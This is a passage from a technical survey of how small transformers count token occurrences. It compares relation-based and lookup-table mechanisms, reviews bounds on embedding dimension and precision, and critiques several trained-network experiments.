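| Quarter circle, as in the paper | 4 | 0.9995 | about 6,100 |

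Number systems with a base larger than two lie between the binary codes and the circle. They need fewer coordinates than binary codes but have larger overlaps.

A large κ requires precise arithmetic because it multiplies every score. On the quarter circle, a match scores about 6,100 and the nearest mismatch only 3 less. Half-precision numbers of this size are 4 apart, so rounding can give both the same score. Single-precision numbers are about 0.0005 apart, which is precise enough. But with a vocabulary of 1,000, κ would have to be about 6 million, and single-precision numbers of that size are 0.5 apart. Rounding the score of a match up by 0.25 raises its weight relative to the BOS token by 28%, which makes five copies look like more than six.

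Binary codes need a much smaller κ, since their 1 − J shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T. With 1,000 tokens and L = 10, they need a κ of about 52. Yehudai and colleagues still expect problems with optimization and precision because the scores grow with log L, and they prove a related limit for all transformers with bounded weights.

Behrens and colleagues trained no network that reached a perfect solution with as few as four dimensions. They suggest that such solutions are hard to learn because they require extreme precision. The smallest perfect solutions that training produced are close in size to the binary construction.

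Training also seems to arrange the embeddings to suit the task. When Behrens and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, accuracy at d < T was lower than with learned embeddings, and the difference was especially large for *bos+sftm* at some sizes. This may be because, in the formula for κ, a single pair of close embeddings determines J, and therefore how sharp the softmax has to be for the entire vocabulary. Training can move that pair apart if the embeddings are not frozen.

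## Which algorithm training finds at each width

A network can count with hand-built weights, but training may never find those weights or equivalent ones. To see what training does find, Behrens and colleagues trained 5,880 networks with T = 32 and L = 10, five for each combination of mixing, d and p. Both d and p took the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 23, 32, 45, 64, 91 and 128.

Each network trained for about 156,000 steps, with 32 fresh sequences per step. Training used a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives the correct count a high probability, and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 10⁻³. Adam is a form of gradient descent that scales the step for each parameter separately. The accuracy figures come from 3,000 further sequences, or 30,000 answers, so a difference of a full percentage point is too large to be due to chance in which sequences were tested.

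The sampler draws the size of each sequence's first block uniformly from 1 to 10 and then splits the remaining positions in the same way. (The paper's listing lacks a −1 that the procedure needs to end.) The block sizes have the same distribution as the cycle lengths of a random permutation, where the expected number of cycles of length k is 1/k. A block of size k covers k positions, so each count from 1 to 10 occurs at one position per sequence on average.

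A network that always gives the same answer is right 10% of the time. One that always gives the size of the largest block, regardless of the token, is right about 70% of the time. So even 70% accuracy is not evidence that a network connects counts with tokens.

### The accuracy map

Behrens and colleagues report the mean accuracy at each size and mark the sizes where at least one of the five runs exceeded 99% or reached 100%. The results fall into these regions:

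| Mixing | d | p | Mechanism available | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dot, bos, bos+sftm | 32 or more | 1 to 31 | relation-based | close to 100% |
| dot, bos, bos+sftm | 32 or more | 32 or more | both | close to 100%, but the best *dot* networks slip to about 99% |
| dot+sftm, lin, lin+sftm | 32 or more | 1 to 31 | none known | clearly lower |
| dot+sftm, lin, lin+sftm | 32 or more | 32 or more | inventory-based | close to 100% |
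| dot, bos | 12 to 31 | 32 or more | inventory-based, with squared overlaps | almost perfect in some runs |
| bos+sftm | 8 to 31 | 1 or more | relation-based, with a sharp softmax | near 100% in some runs, with large variation |

The BOS token has a large effect even though it adds only d parameters. Without it, softmax attention needs as wide a feed-forward layer as *lin*, whose mixing can't depend on the tokens.

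The grid is too coarse to test some of the theory. It has no value between 23 and 32, and the bounds on d for *lin* with a lookup table and for *dot* with one neuron (29 and 30) both fall in that gap. These two bounds are low enough to test with d = 23 only at L = 5. The map also can't show whether inventory-based counting needs exactly 32 neurons or would work with 28.

Low d saves more parameters than low p. The following sizes are on the grid, and a known construction or a near-perfect trained network exists for each:

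| Mixing | d | p | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| bos+sftm | 8 | 1 | 421 |
| dot | 12 | 32 | 1,418 |
| lin | 32 | 32 | 2,510 |
| dot | 32 | 1 | 3,125 |
| bos | 32 | 1 | 3,157 |
| dot+sftm | 32 | 32 | 4,458 |

For *dot*, a lookup table uses fewer parameters overall, even though it needs 32 times as many hidden neurons. It works with more overlap between embeddings, so d can be smaller, and the size of the attention matrices is proportional to d².

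### What cannot exist and what training misses

Low accuracy on the map can mean that no suitable weights exist, or that they exist and training doesn't find them.

Like *dot+sftm*, *lin* and *lin+sftm* cannot solve the task with one hidden neuron. For *lin*, suppose two tokens s and t have embeddings with different projections on the neuron's direction. Surrounding an s with copies of t instead of s shifts the neuron's value in one direction, if at all, and surrounding a t with copies of s instead of t shifts it in the other. Both changes reduce the count from 10 to 1, so the values for "1" would have to lie above those for "10" at one token and below them at the other. This is impossible when each count's score is a linear function of one neuron's value. If all the projections are equal, the neuron's value never changes.

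The question is open for widths between 2 and 31 neurons. Behrens and colleagues infer from the behaviour of trained networks that a lookup table needs at least T neurons. But that inference isn't a proof, and narrower layers do work for very large vocabularies.

In other cases, training fails to find suitable weights that certainly exist. *Bos+sftm* can solve the task with d = 4, but no trained network did. The best accuracy of *dot* falls by a percentage point when p grows to 32, although the wider network would compute the same function as the narrower one if it had the same weights and the output weights of its additional neurons were zero.

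Accuracy varies between random starts, especially for *bos+sftm* when d and p are both below T, where some runs come relatively close to 100%. The mean accuracy in this region therefore understates what the networks can represent.

The experiment with frozen random embeddings also separates the two causes. Freezing reduced accuracy at d < T, but it shouldn't reduce capacity at d ≥ T, because random vectors are then almost certainly linearly independent and the other weights can compensate for their overlaps. W_Q and W_K can turn the overlaps into scores of exactly 1 and 0, and each column of W₁ can pick out a single token. Exact counting therefore works with linearly independent embeddings, and orthogonality only simplifies the construction.

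Behrens and colleagues added a second layer, which repeated the mixing and feed-forward steps with separate weights, and the results hardly changed. Networks reached perfect accuracy over a slightly wider range of sizes, with the largest differences along the boundary between success and failure. The researchers suggest that the extra layer helps optimization and makes the networks more robust to overlapping embeddings.

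The two-layer networks have no residual connection around the feed-forward layer. With p = 1, the first layer therefore passes on a single number per position, which has to encode both the token's identity and any information about its count. A standard transformer doesn't have this bottleneck, so a second layer might help it more.

### Where both mechanisms fit

*Dot*, *bos* and *bos+sftm* can count with either mechanism once d and p are both at least T, and it is unclear which one training finds. *Dot* drops from 100% to 99% where a lookup table becomes possible, so the drop could come from an imperfect mixture of the two mechanisms. It could also come from a wider layer making training noisier.

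The singular values of W₁ don't show conclusively which algorithm training found. A layer that measures only the counting direction should have one dominant singular value, whereas a lookup table should have 32 large ones. In these three variants, Behrens and colleagues often found the largest value far above the others, but a small drop after the 32nd is still visible.

That drop is weak evidence of a lookup table. Every mixed token is a weighted sum of embeddings, so it lies in a space of at most 32 dimensions, or 33 with a BOS token. The gradient for W₁ is made of the same vectors, so plain gradient descent would change W₁ mainly within this space and leave the other directions near their random starting values. Adam's separate scaling of each parameter blurs the effect, but either mechanism should still produce some drop. The dominant first value is more informative, although it doesn't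 show that the output depends on that direction.

An intervention on the mixed token would be a better test. With orthogonal embeddings and scores of 1 and 0, the mixed token at a B in the running example [A, B, D, D, B, B] is 4e_B. If an experimenter replaced it with e_B + 3e_C, the component along the shared counting direction would still be 4, so a relation-based layer would still output 3. In a lookup table, the neuron for B would lose three quarters of its input, and the answer would change. In a trained network, the experimenter would have to adjust the amounts to keep the component along the suspected counting direction the same.

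Behrens and colleagues report no such test for *dot* with a wide feed-forward layer.

The experimenter could also give every position the attention score of a match. The neuron for B would then receive as much of e_B as before, so a lookup table would keep working, but the total along the counting direction would become the same for every count. A network that mixes the mechanisms should respond partially to both interventions, and the sizes of the responses would indicate how much it relies on each mechanism.

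### Longer sequences and other vocabularies

With vocabularies of 15 and 64 tokens at L = 10, the results largely match the predicted regions, as they do at T = 32. Increasing the sequence length has a larger effect. Results at L = 15 are only slightly worse than at L = 10, but accuracy collapses at L = 30, where it also seems to rise, fall and rise again as d grows, a pattern known as double descent.

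Overlapping embeddings explain some of this decline at d < T, but theory predicts no decline at d ≥ T. Behrens and colleagues kept the training budget the same at every length L. Their sampler produces each count once per sequence on average at every L, so a shortage of examples for individual counts can't explain the decline.

The output layer may be part of the problem. In the readout for a single neuron, the offsets in b₂ span a range L² − 1 times the correct class's lead over its neighbours, so a lead of 1 requires a range of 99 at L = 10 and 899 at L = 30. Adam typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, so two offsets can move apart by roughly 312 in 156,000 steps. This allows a lead of about 3 at L = 10, which makes the correct count more than 20 times as probable as its neighbours. At L = 30, the lead is at most about 0.35, and the correct count is only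 1.4 times as probable.

The correct count would still have the highest score in both cases, but at L = 30 the loss would be far from its minimum when training stopped. Wider layers have other ways to produce the scores, so this can't explain the whole collapse. A higher learning rate, or a learnable factor that multiplies all the scores, would test this explanation.

When Shaffy and colleagues trained classifiers to count the spaces in a text, training failed without such a factor. In the successful networks, with the factor divided out, the smallest lead of the correct class fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000.

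They also measured how far training falls short of their construction. They trained networks that output a number and apply layer normalization with a learned scale after attention, and they capped the length of every trainable vector. With a cap of 3,000, the construction guarantees correct counts on inputs of up to 86,535 tokens, but the trained networks counted correctly only up to 10,000 tokens.

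### Two solutions in the same network

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) show in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* that one network can solve the histogram task in at least two ways. Their network has softmax attention, learned positional embeddings and layer normalization, but no residual connection. They set T = L = 15, drew every token independently and uniformly, and trained on 35,000 sequences.

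To steer the network towards different solutions, the researchers gave tokens and positions separate halves of the embedding. They then froze some weights at zero so that the attention scores could depend on only one half.

When the scores depended on positions, the attention matrix was nearly the same for every input and resembled the identity matrix. Each position's own token got extra weight, the other tokens were mixed in about evenly, and the feed-forward layer did the counting. Cui and colleagues call this the positional solution. It is inventory-based counting in which the extra weight on the position's own token replaces the missing residual connection.

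In the semantic solution, the attention scores depended on tokens, and equal tokens attended more to each other. Both solutions averaged just under 99.9% accuracy over ten runs.

Trained *dot+sftm* networks give equal tokens more attention, as the semantic solution does, but then rely on a lookup table. The semantic solution is therefore not equivalent to relation-based counting. Cui and colleagues inspected the attention matrices but did not test how the feed-forward layer uses the attention output.

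The accuracy figures also barely measure performance on large counts. With 15 uniform draws from 15 tokens, about 99.8% of positions have a count of five or less, so a network could fail on most of the higher counts and still score nearly the same.

To check whether the solutions were stable, Cui and colleagues unfroze all the weights, added a little random noise and trained for another 100 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. The weights moved about 0.5 or 0.6, compared with about 160 during the original training, and the attention patterns remained, so neither solution turned into the other. But the freezing had already determined which solution each run would find, so the experiment doesn't show which one ordinary training tends to find.

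The main theorem-like result in Cui and colleagues' paper concerns a simpler task, in which a network learns to imitate a target attention layer that mixes two random vectors partly by content and partly by position. They calculate which solution has the lowest training loss when the dimension d and the number of training sequences grow in proportion. The positional solution has the lowest loss when there are few sequences per dimension, but the semantic solution takes over once that ratio passes a sharp threshold. The threshold is higher when position matters more in the target.

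Training doesn't necessarily find the solution with the lowest loss. Gradient descent reached the two predicted minima when it started near them, but from random starts it ended in either one or got stuck elsewhere. A follow-up, *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025), finds a region in which training is slowed because it first moves at right angles to the direction of the best solutions. It also describes a variant with the target's positional encoding inside the softmax, where the best solution changes gradually from semantic to positional, without a sharp threshold.

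These results give reason to doubt that a given size always leads to the same mechanism. They don't predict what happens on the map of Behrens and colleagues, whose networks have no positional embeddings and see fresh sequences throughout training.

### Which layer learns first

Differences in how fast the layers learn could also favour one mechanism. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* reports that a network learning the histogram task at first produces almost nothing but repeated outputs. The loss plateaus, then drops suddenly.

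The paper investigates the cause of the plateau on another task, in which each output after the first is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17, and finds that attention is the bottleneck there. Attention gradually shifts towards the right positions while the loss is still nearly flat. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 shortens the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthens it. The plateau disappears if the network starts with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained one, but not if it starts with only a fully trained feed-forward layer or with fully trained embeddings without the attention weights.

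Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove a related result for deciding whether a word contains a particular symbol, a simpler task than counting. Their network has one attention score and one output weight per symbol. An attention score can affect the answer only if its symbol's output weight differs from the attention-weighted average of the output weights, so the attention scores receive no gradient while all the output weights are equal.

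Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then continues on the output weights. It fails for at least some choices of the symbol if the one attention step comes first and only the output weights are trained afterwards. It also fails if only one of the two layers learns. When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together, the output weights separated before the attention scores did.

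Shaffy and colleagues saw a similar delay in counting itself. In their networks without layer normalization, gradient descent soon made the vectors long enough for correct counting. The required gap between attention scores grew far more slowly, and most of the networks came close to rounding correctly but did not succeed.

If attention is also slow to train in the histogram task, networks with softmax can learn a lookup table earlier than relation-based counting. A lookup table needs only roughly uniform mixing, which softmax provides from the start of training as long as the scores are small. Relation-based counting needs attention that separates matches from mismatches. A wide *bos+sftm* network might therefore begin with a lookup table and later replace it with relation-based counting, or keep both. Behrens and colleagues examined the mechanisms only in fully trained networks. Testing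 a network at regular intervals during training, by replacing copies of e_B with e_C, would show whether the mechanism changes.

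## Limits on exact counting for long inputs and large vocabularies

Yehudai and colleagues prove that long inputs and very large vocabularies make exact counting harder. They also describe a sharp transition when the embedding dimension d equals the vocabulary size T, claiming that counting becomes much harder once T exceeds d and that the network's weights must then grow polynomially with T. None of their proofs places a transition at d = T. For a single query token, the vocabulary starts to matter at a dimension closer to log T.

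### How close two tokens have to be

Several of the bounds depend on how far apart T embeddings can be. Suppose that every embedding has length at most R, and let δ be the smallest distance between any two of them. Balls of radius δ/2 around the embeddings don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius R + δ/2. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so T(δ/2)^d is at most (R + δ/2)^d, which gives

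δ ≤ 2R/(T^(1/d) − 1)

A network's Lipschitz constant limits how much its output can change per unit change in its input. If two tokens are very close and this constant is small, the network gives nearly the same answer when one token replaces the other.

Theorem 4.5 applies this to query count. Let u and v be the two closest tokens. In a sequence of N copies of u followed by one more u, the last token occurs N + 1 times. In N copies of v followed by a u, it occurs once. The correct answers differ by N, so if the two outputs are closer together than that, at least one of them is wrong by half of what is missing. For a network with r layers and H heads per layer, whose value matrices stretch vectors by at most a factor of K₁ and whose feed-forward layers have Lipschitz constant K₂, the theorem guarantees an error of at least

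N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^r · R/(T^(1/d) − 1)

on one of the two sequences. (Residual connections also pass differences along, so the factor for each layer should be (1 + H·K₁)(1 + K₂). This changes the constant but not the role of T and d.)

With d fixed, T^(1/d) increases as T grows, contrary to the paper's comment that it approaches 1. At d = 4, it is 2.4 for 32 tokens and 10 for 10,000 tokens. As it increases, the second term shrinks and the guaranteed error approaches N/2, so the paper's conclusion that d has to grow with log T is still right for the networks that the theorem covers. If T^(1/d) did approach 1, the second term would become huge and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

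That is what happens when d is large. For T = 512:

| d | T^(1/d) | Packing limit on the smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.76 | 0.53R |
| 8 | 2.18 | 1.69R |
| 16 | 1.48 | 4.2R |
| 64 | 1.10 | 19.5R |
| 512 | 1.01 | 163R |

Two vectors of length R are never more than 2R apart, so only the first two rows are informative. The packing argument starts to matter when T exceeds 2^d, which is 65,536 tokens at d = 16 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ at d = 64. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with d = 16, 32 and 64 on at most 512 tokens, so for all of them the theorem requires no more weight growth than for a tiny vocabulary.

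Error-correcting codes show that embeddings can stay well separated at these sizes. A standard BCH code contains 1,024 binary strings of 64 digits, any two of which differ in at least 28 places. Written with +1 and −1 and scaled to length R, these strings are at least 1.32R apart, while orthogonal embeddings are 1.41R apart. Fitting 512 tokens into 64 dimensions therefore reduces the smallest distance by about 6%. With T = 2d there is no reduction, since d orthogonal vectors and their negatives are all at least 1.41R apart.

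### A marker gets around the first bound

Theorem 4.5 puts no limit on W_Q and W_K, the matrices that determine the attention scores. The proof works for any choice of these matrices because it compares a sequence containing both u and v with a sequence of only u. In the all-u sequence, every position has the same value vector, so the attention average equals that vector whatever the attention weights are. In the mixed sequence, the average lies between the value vectors of u and v, so its distance from u's value vector is at most the distance between the two. The same reasoning applies to the next layer.

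The proof doesn't apply if one position in the all-u sequence differs from the others. With a BOS token in front and sharp matching, the BOS token gets 1/(N + 2) of the attention in the all-u sequence and 1/2 in the other sequence. A large enough κ produces this difference however close u and v are. A tag on the last position, as in CountAttend, has the same effect.

The paper's definition of a transformer includes positional embeddings, but the proof leaves them out. This gap is serious because softmax networks without a marker or position information can count only at a fixed length.

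The four-dimensional construction by Behrens and colleagues shows that the theorem is false for networks with a marker. For sequences of length 10 (N = 9), an added feed-forward layer can turn the BOS token's share, 1/(k + 1), back into k. The layer's steepest piece lies between counts of 9 and 10 and has a slope of 110, so K₂ is 110 for any vocabulary. The network has one head, and its value matrix is the identity. As T grows, the theorem's guaranteed error approaches 4.5, but the construction's actual error stays as close to zero as desired if κ is large enough and the arithmetic is precise enough. A large vocabulary forces some weights in W_Q and W_K to grow, but the theorem does not account for those matrices.

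### Sensitivity of the whole network

Theorem 5.2 avoids this gap. It concerns the most frequent element task, which is to report the count of the most common token, and it treats the network as a single function, with Lipschitz constant Λ, that maps L embeddings to an answer.

With L copies of u, the correct answer is L. Replacing half of them with the nearest token v lowers the answer to L/2. Each replaced embedding moves by δ, so the input as a whole moves by δ√(L/2), and Λ has to be at least √(L/2)/δ. The packing limit then gives

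Λ ≥ √(L/2) · (T^(1/d) − 1)/(2R)

which Yehudai and colleagues write as a growth rate of (√L/R)·T^(1/d). Markers and position tags don't affect the argument because they are the same in both inputs. Depth doesn't matter either.

The argument also works for query count. Replacing the first L − 1 copies of u with v, while keeping the last, lowers the answer from L to 1, so Λ must be at least √(L − 1)/δ. This bound is a sound replacement for Theorem 4.5 and also applies to the four-dimensional construction.

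The vocabulary size T has little effect on this bound unless d is small. The bound grows polynomially in T, as the paper says, but the exponent is 1/d. At T = 512, lowering d from 512 to 64 raises T^(1/d) from 1.01 to 1.10. Doubling the vocabulary raises T^(1/d) by about 1% at d = 64 and by 19% at d = 4.

Any network that counts exactly has to become more sensitive as its inputs get longer. Orthogonal embeddings are 1.41R apart, so even at d = T, Λ must be at least √L/(2R), which is 5/R for 100 tokens and 10/R for 400.

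A large Λ doesn't require large weights in any one place. Longer embeddings lower the requirement, and the factors of successive layers multiply, so six layers that each contribute a factor of 3.2 give a factor of about 1,000. For counting with a marker, the effect of crowding is easier to see in κ. With L = 100, the sufficient κ from the CountAttend formula is 5.3 for orthogonal embeddings and 6.1, only 14% more, for the 64-dimensional code above, which covers up to 1,024 tokens.

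### The most frequent element in one layer

Theorem 5.1, by contrast, holds for any weights, however large. It shows that a one-layer network can find the count of the most frequent element only if the product dhb grows at least in proportion to the smaller of T and L, where h is the number of heads and b is the number of bits in each stored number.

The proof treats the network's computation as a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a subset of the numbers 1 to n, and together they must determine whether the subsets share a number. Any deterministic method requires them to exchange at least n bits in the worst case, which is a classic result in communication complexity.

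Alice writes n tokens. For each number j she writes the shared token s_j if j is in her set, and otherwise a token y_j that only she uses. Bob does the same with s_j and his own token z_j. If n = 3, Alice has {1, 3} and Bob has {2, 3}, the sequence is

[s₁, y₂, s₃, z₁, s₂, s₃]

Here s₃ occurs twice because 3 is in both sets. If the sets had nothing in common, every token would occur once. The most-frequent-element answer is therefore 2 if the sets overlap and 1 if they don't.

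Alice and Bob can compute this answer by simulating the network at one final position, whose token they both know. Alice adds up the softmax numerators for her half and sends Bob the total. Bob adds his own total and sends back the full denominator. Alice then sends the weighted sum of her value vectors, which has d numbers per head. Bob adds his part and runs the feed-forward layer without further communication. The exchange takes about h(d + 2)b bits, which must be at least n. The sequence has 2n tokens apart from the final one, drawn from up to 3n different ones, which is why both L and T appear in the theorem.

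The limit applies only at fairly large sizes. One head with d = 16 and 32-bit numbers can pass on up to 576 bits. The proof requires a sequence longer than 1,152 tokens and a vocabulary larger than 1,728 to exceed that capacity. It does not rule out any of the networks that Yehudai and colleagues trained.

A two-layer transformer avoids this limit. The first layer can count how often each position's token appears, and the second can attend to the position with the highest count. Under a causal mask, each position counts only the copies so far, but the count is complete at each token's last copy. Yehudai and colleagues suggest a two-layer design of this kind for d = T. If the first layer uses sharp attention and a marker, d needs to grow only with log T.

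This limit doesn't apply to query count, even in one layer. Alice and Bob both know which token to count, so Alice can tell Bob how many copies she has, which takes about log₂ L bits.

### Fewer dimensions than tokens, even in one layer

Theorem 5.3 shows that at d = T, a transformer with one layer and one head can solve the most-frequent-element task by using a wide feed-forward layer to find the largest entry of the histogram. The number of bits needed for the counts grows with log L, so d·h·b is of order T·log L, slightly above the lower bound.

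However, the two results match only in the product. A network can use fewer dimensions if each number holds more bits. The running example [A, B, D, D, B, B] fits into two dimensions with these embeddings:

A = (1, 0), B = (7, 0), C = (0, 1), D = (0, 7)

The sum over the sequence is (22, 14). Since 22 is 3 × 7 + 1 and 14 is 2 × 7 + 0, the base-7 digits are the counts of all four letters: three Bs, one A, two Ds and no C. The base only has to be larger than L, so that no count spills over into the next digit. (The residual connection would add the last token's embedding to the average. A base of 2L + 1 leaves room for that.)

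For L = 100, two such digits fit into a single-precision number, so d = T/2 is enough for an exact one-layer solution. The feed-forward layer has to extract the digits, which requires many neurons and steep slopes, and gradient descent may well never find such weights. Still, exact counting can be possible below d = T, where the simplest construction stops working.

### Networks trained from scratch

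Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers on query count with d = 16, 32 and 64, sequence lengths of 50, 100 and 200, and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. They trained each network for 3,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences, about 1.5 million sequences in all, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They drew tokens uniformly and made sure the query token occurred at least once.

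The descriptions of the set-up are inconsistent in places. The main text calls the networks encoder-decoder transformers, while the appendix describes decoder-only transformers with a causal mask and learned positional embeddings. The main text also states that the network outputs the frequency of every possible token, but the task definition has a single answer.

The error measure is the absolute error divided by the expected count, so 0.1 means a typical answer is off by 10% of the expected count. The main text gives the expected count as L/T and the appendix as L/T + 1. At L = 50 and T = 512 these are 0.098 and 1.098, so the measured error for the same mistake would be about 11 times as large under the first formula.

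For every d, the error rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, until the networks did no better than a constant guess. With larger d, they reached that point at a larger vocabulary size. At L = 100 and d = 64, adding layers and heads also reduced the error and let the networks handle larger vocabularies, but all of them eventually did no better than a constant guess. The abstract reports a strict drop in performance at the theoretical threshold, but the results section describes a gradual decline that reaches the level of a constant guess once T "sufficiently exceeds" d.

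Crowded embeddings are one possible cause, but two other things change when the vocabulary size T grows and the training budget stays the same. First, the query token is less likely to be repeated. When 50 tokens are drawn from 512, it occurs only once in about 91% of sequences, so a network that always answers 1 is usually right. Second, the network sees fewer training examples per token. At T = 16, each token is the query in about 96,000 training sequences. At T = 512, each is the query in about 3,000, and it occurs more than once in fewer than 300 of those.

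A network with T = 512 and d = 512 would distinguish between these explanations. If it also failed under the same budget, crowding could not be the cause. But the experiments only go up to d = 64, so no network with more than 64 tokens can have all its embeddings orthogonal.

Behrens and colleagues provide the best evidence against a sharp threshold in training, since some of their networks with T = 32 came close to 100% accuracy at d = 8 and d = 12. However, they used much shorter sequences and trained each network on more of them.

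Networks did much worse on the most-frequent-element task. Yehudai and colleagues trained networks with three layers and three heads at L = 50, and these barely beat a constant guess even with 16 tokens. Crowding can't explain this result, because d was at least 16, enough for all the embeddings to be orthogonal. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that the task is hard because the network has to track all the counts at once and then compare them, which attention and feed-forward layers do poorly.

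The constant guess is also a strong baseline here. In 50 uniform draws from 16 tokens, the highest count is between 5 and 8 about 90% of the time, so always guessing 6 is off by only about one on average.

Transformers can do well on the closely related task of naming the most frequent token, or mode. Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer networks with d = 512 on this task, and the networks generalized to inputs at least 10 tokens longer than any in training. Even those trained on at most 10 tokens had a median accuracy of 50% at length 60. Each sequence contained only five of the 52 symbols, and the researchers adjusted ties so that one token was always the most frequent. The network output the token and not its count, so it never had to output a number larger than those seen in training. Any of these differences, or the much larger network, could explain the better result.

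### Longer inputs and unseen tokens

A network that has learned a general method of counting should handle longer inputs and new tokens. Yehudai and colleagues tested this with networks trained at T = 32 and L = 50. On sequences of up to 400 tokens, the error rose sharply once the length exceeded 50.

Almost any network would fail in this set-up, so the result is not good evidence for their conclusion that the model failed to learn the algorithm of counting. With learned positional embeddings, the vectors for positions 51 to 400 are never trained and keep their random starting values. The correct counts are also larger than nearly all those seen in training, where only about one sequence in a thousand has a count of 8 or more. At L = 400, the average count is 13.5. Either problem could make a network fail even if it compared tokens perfectly.

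Yehudai and colleagues point out that in an ordinary embedding table, a token that never occurs in training has an untrained vector, so the network is certain to fail on it. They therefore tried two other kinds of embedding. In one, each token is an integer, fed to the network as a single continuous number. In the other, each token gets a random vector that training doesn't change. With both, the absolute error on unseen tokens stayed flat as the vocabulary grew, while the standard network failed completely.

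Only one of the two counting mechanisms could produce the result for random vectors. A lookup table has no neuron for a new token, but attention that has learned to compare the training tokens can often compare new random vectors too. If the networks do count unseen tokens correctly, they probably compare tokens in attention.

But a flat absolute error is weak evidence of correct counting. At a fixed length, true counts get closer to 1 as the vocabulary grows, so a network that always predicted a small count would also have a small absolute error. The paper does not use absolute error for its main experiments for this reason. The network also generalized with continuous embeddings, which is puzzling because they place all the tokens on a line, where neighbours are as crowded as they can be. If closeness were the main obstacle, this should have been the worst case.

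### Which position encodings extend to larger counts

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, separate these causes of failure. They trained causal transformers with one, two or four layers, eight heads and d = 1,024. In every training sequence, they started numbering the positions at a random integer, so that all position numbers received training. They compared five ways of supplying position information:

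- none at all, apart from the causal mask
- fixed sine waves added to the embeddings
- learned positional embeddings
- rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position
- a single extra coordinate that holds the position as a number

In the most relevant task, the network outputs a running count after each symbol. Chang and Bisk begin each sequence with a number to count from, which introduces the words for large numbers without requiring long sequences. If the starting number is 70, the correct outputs are 71, 72, 73 and so on. The networks are trained on sequences of 50 symbols and tested on sequences of 100.

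Two further tasks test other skills. In selective counting, the sequence contains ten different symbols, and each position reports how often its own symbol has occurred so far. This is the histogram task with a causal mask. The test sequences are longer than those in training, but no count exceeds ten. In modular counting, all the symbols are the same, and the count starts again after every ten. The table gives the accuracy of the best of five four-layer networks on the parts of the test sequences beyond the training length:

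| Task | None | Sine waves | Learned | Rotary | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger counts | 46.1% | 48.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.8% |
| Selective, longer inputs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 98.2% |
| Modular | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | 11.8% | 12.1% |

Only rotary encoding extends reliably to larger counts. Its median accuracy over five runs is 96.6%, while the single coordinate drops from 83.8% to a median of 30.7%. But even with rotary encoding, accuracy fell to between 20% and 31% when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. Chang and Bisk know of no general solution that these networks could have learned, and they doubt that the networks found one.

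Training the network on larger counts of another symbol helps. When training included the starting numbers and a second symbol that occurred up to the full range, all five encodings reached at least 95.6% with four layers. The networks transfer a count from one symbol to another much more easily than they go beyond the largest count they have seen.

Rotary encoding does worst on selective counting, probably because it makes attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. To count matches, attention has to give every copy of a token the same score, wherever it appears. Chang and Bisk found that the scores in trained networks varied most with position under rotary encoding.

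They also think the other networks use the first token as a marker in place of a BOS token. Under a causal mask, the first position can attend only to itself, which makes it recognizable when the tokens around it differ. The results with an explicit BOS token support this explanation, since one layer was then enough for the sine-wave and learned encodings to generalize well.

In modular counting all the tokens are identical, so their value vectors are too, and any average of identical vectors is the same vector. The proof of Theorem 4.5 uses the same fact. The causal mask therefore doesn't make the first token recognizable, and neither does rotary encoding, which changes the attention weights but not the value vectors. Networks with rotary or no positional encoding couldn't learn even the training sequences, but both fitted them perfectly once a BOS token was present.

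Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update an internal state, count without this help. In the same experiments, single-layer LSTMs (a type of recurrent network from the 1990s) scored 100% on every task. Such a network can easily add one at each step, whereas a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel.

### Thresholds and fixed precision

Learning whether a count exceeds a fixed number is easier than learning to report the count itself. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how many examples a learner needs before a rule found on short strings must also hold on long ones. They describe rules in C-RASP, a small logical language that can count earlier positions and compare the totals. Whether a rule can be written in C-RASP predicts fairly well whether transformers can extend it to longer inputs.

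One comparison covers three rules for strings of a's and b's. The first requires more than k a's, and the second also requires more a's than b's. The third, a version of parity, requires an even number of a's and at most k of them. The first two have short formulas because k appears only once, as a binary number. The parity formula grows polynomially with k itself because the answer changes with every additional a. The number of examples that guarantees success is therefore polynomial in k for the first two rules and exponential in k for parity.

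In the experiments, the first two also extended to longer strings much better than parity did. The theory gives upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so it doesn't prove that parity needs so many. But it suggests why earlier experiments failed on parity even with k as low as 50, although a suitable formula exists.

Like parity, an exact count changes with every additional copy of a token. The part of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision can compare counts with constants, but it can't subtract one count from another. A fixed-precision transformer can therefore count exactly only up to some maximum, however it is trained.

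Rounding can become a problem at fairly small counts, as the marker trick shows. Its signal is 1/(k + 1), so neighbouring counts give values that differ by a fraction of about 1/k. bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, has eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring counts start to share the same value somewhere between 128 and 256. In float16, the other common 16-bit format, which has eleven digits, this happens between about 1,000 and 2,000. A network could distinguish larger counts by combining several heads or using single precision, but each additional binary digit only doubles the limit.

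## Counting programs and circuits extracted from trained models

Researchers built the weights for most of the mechanisms described so far by hand, then looked for signs of the mechanisms in trained networks. They can also start from a trained network and turn it into readable code, or test its attention heads one at a time.

### Networks that convert to Python

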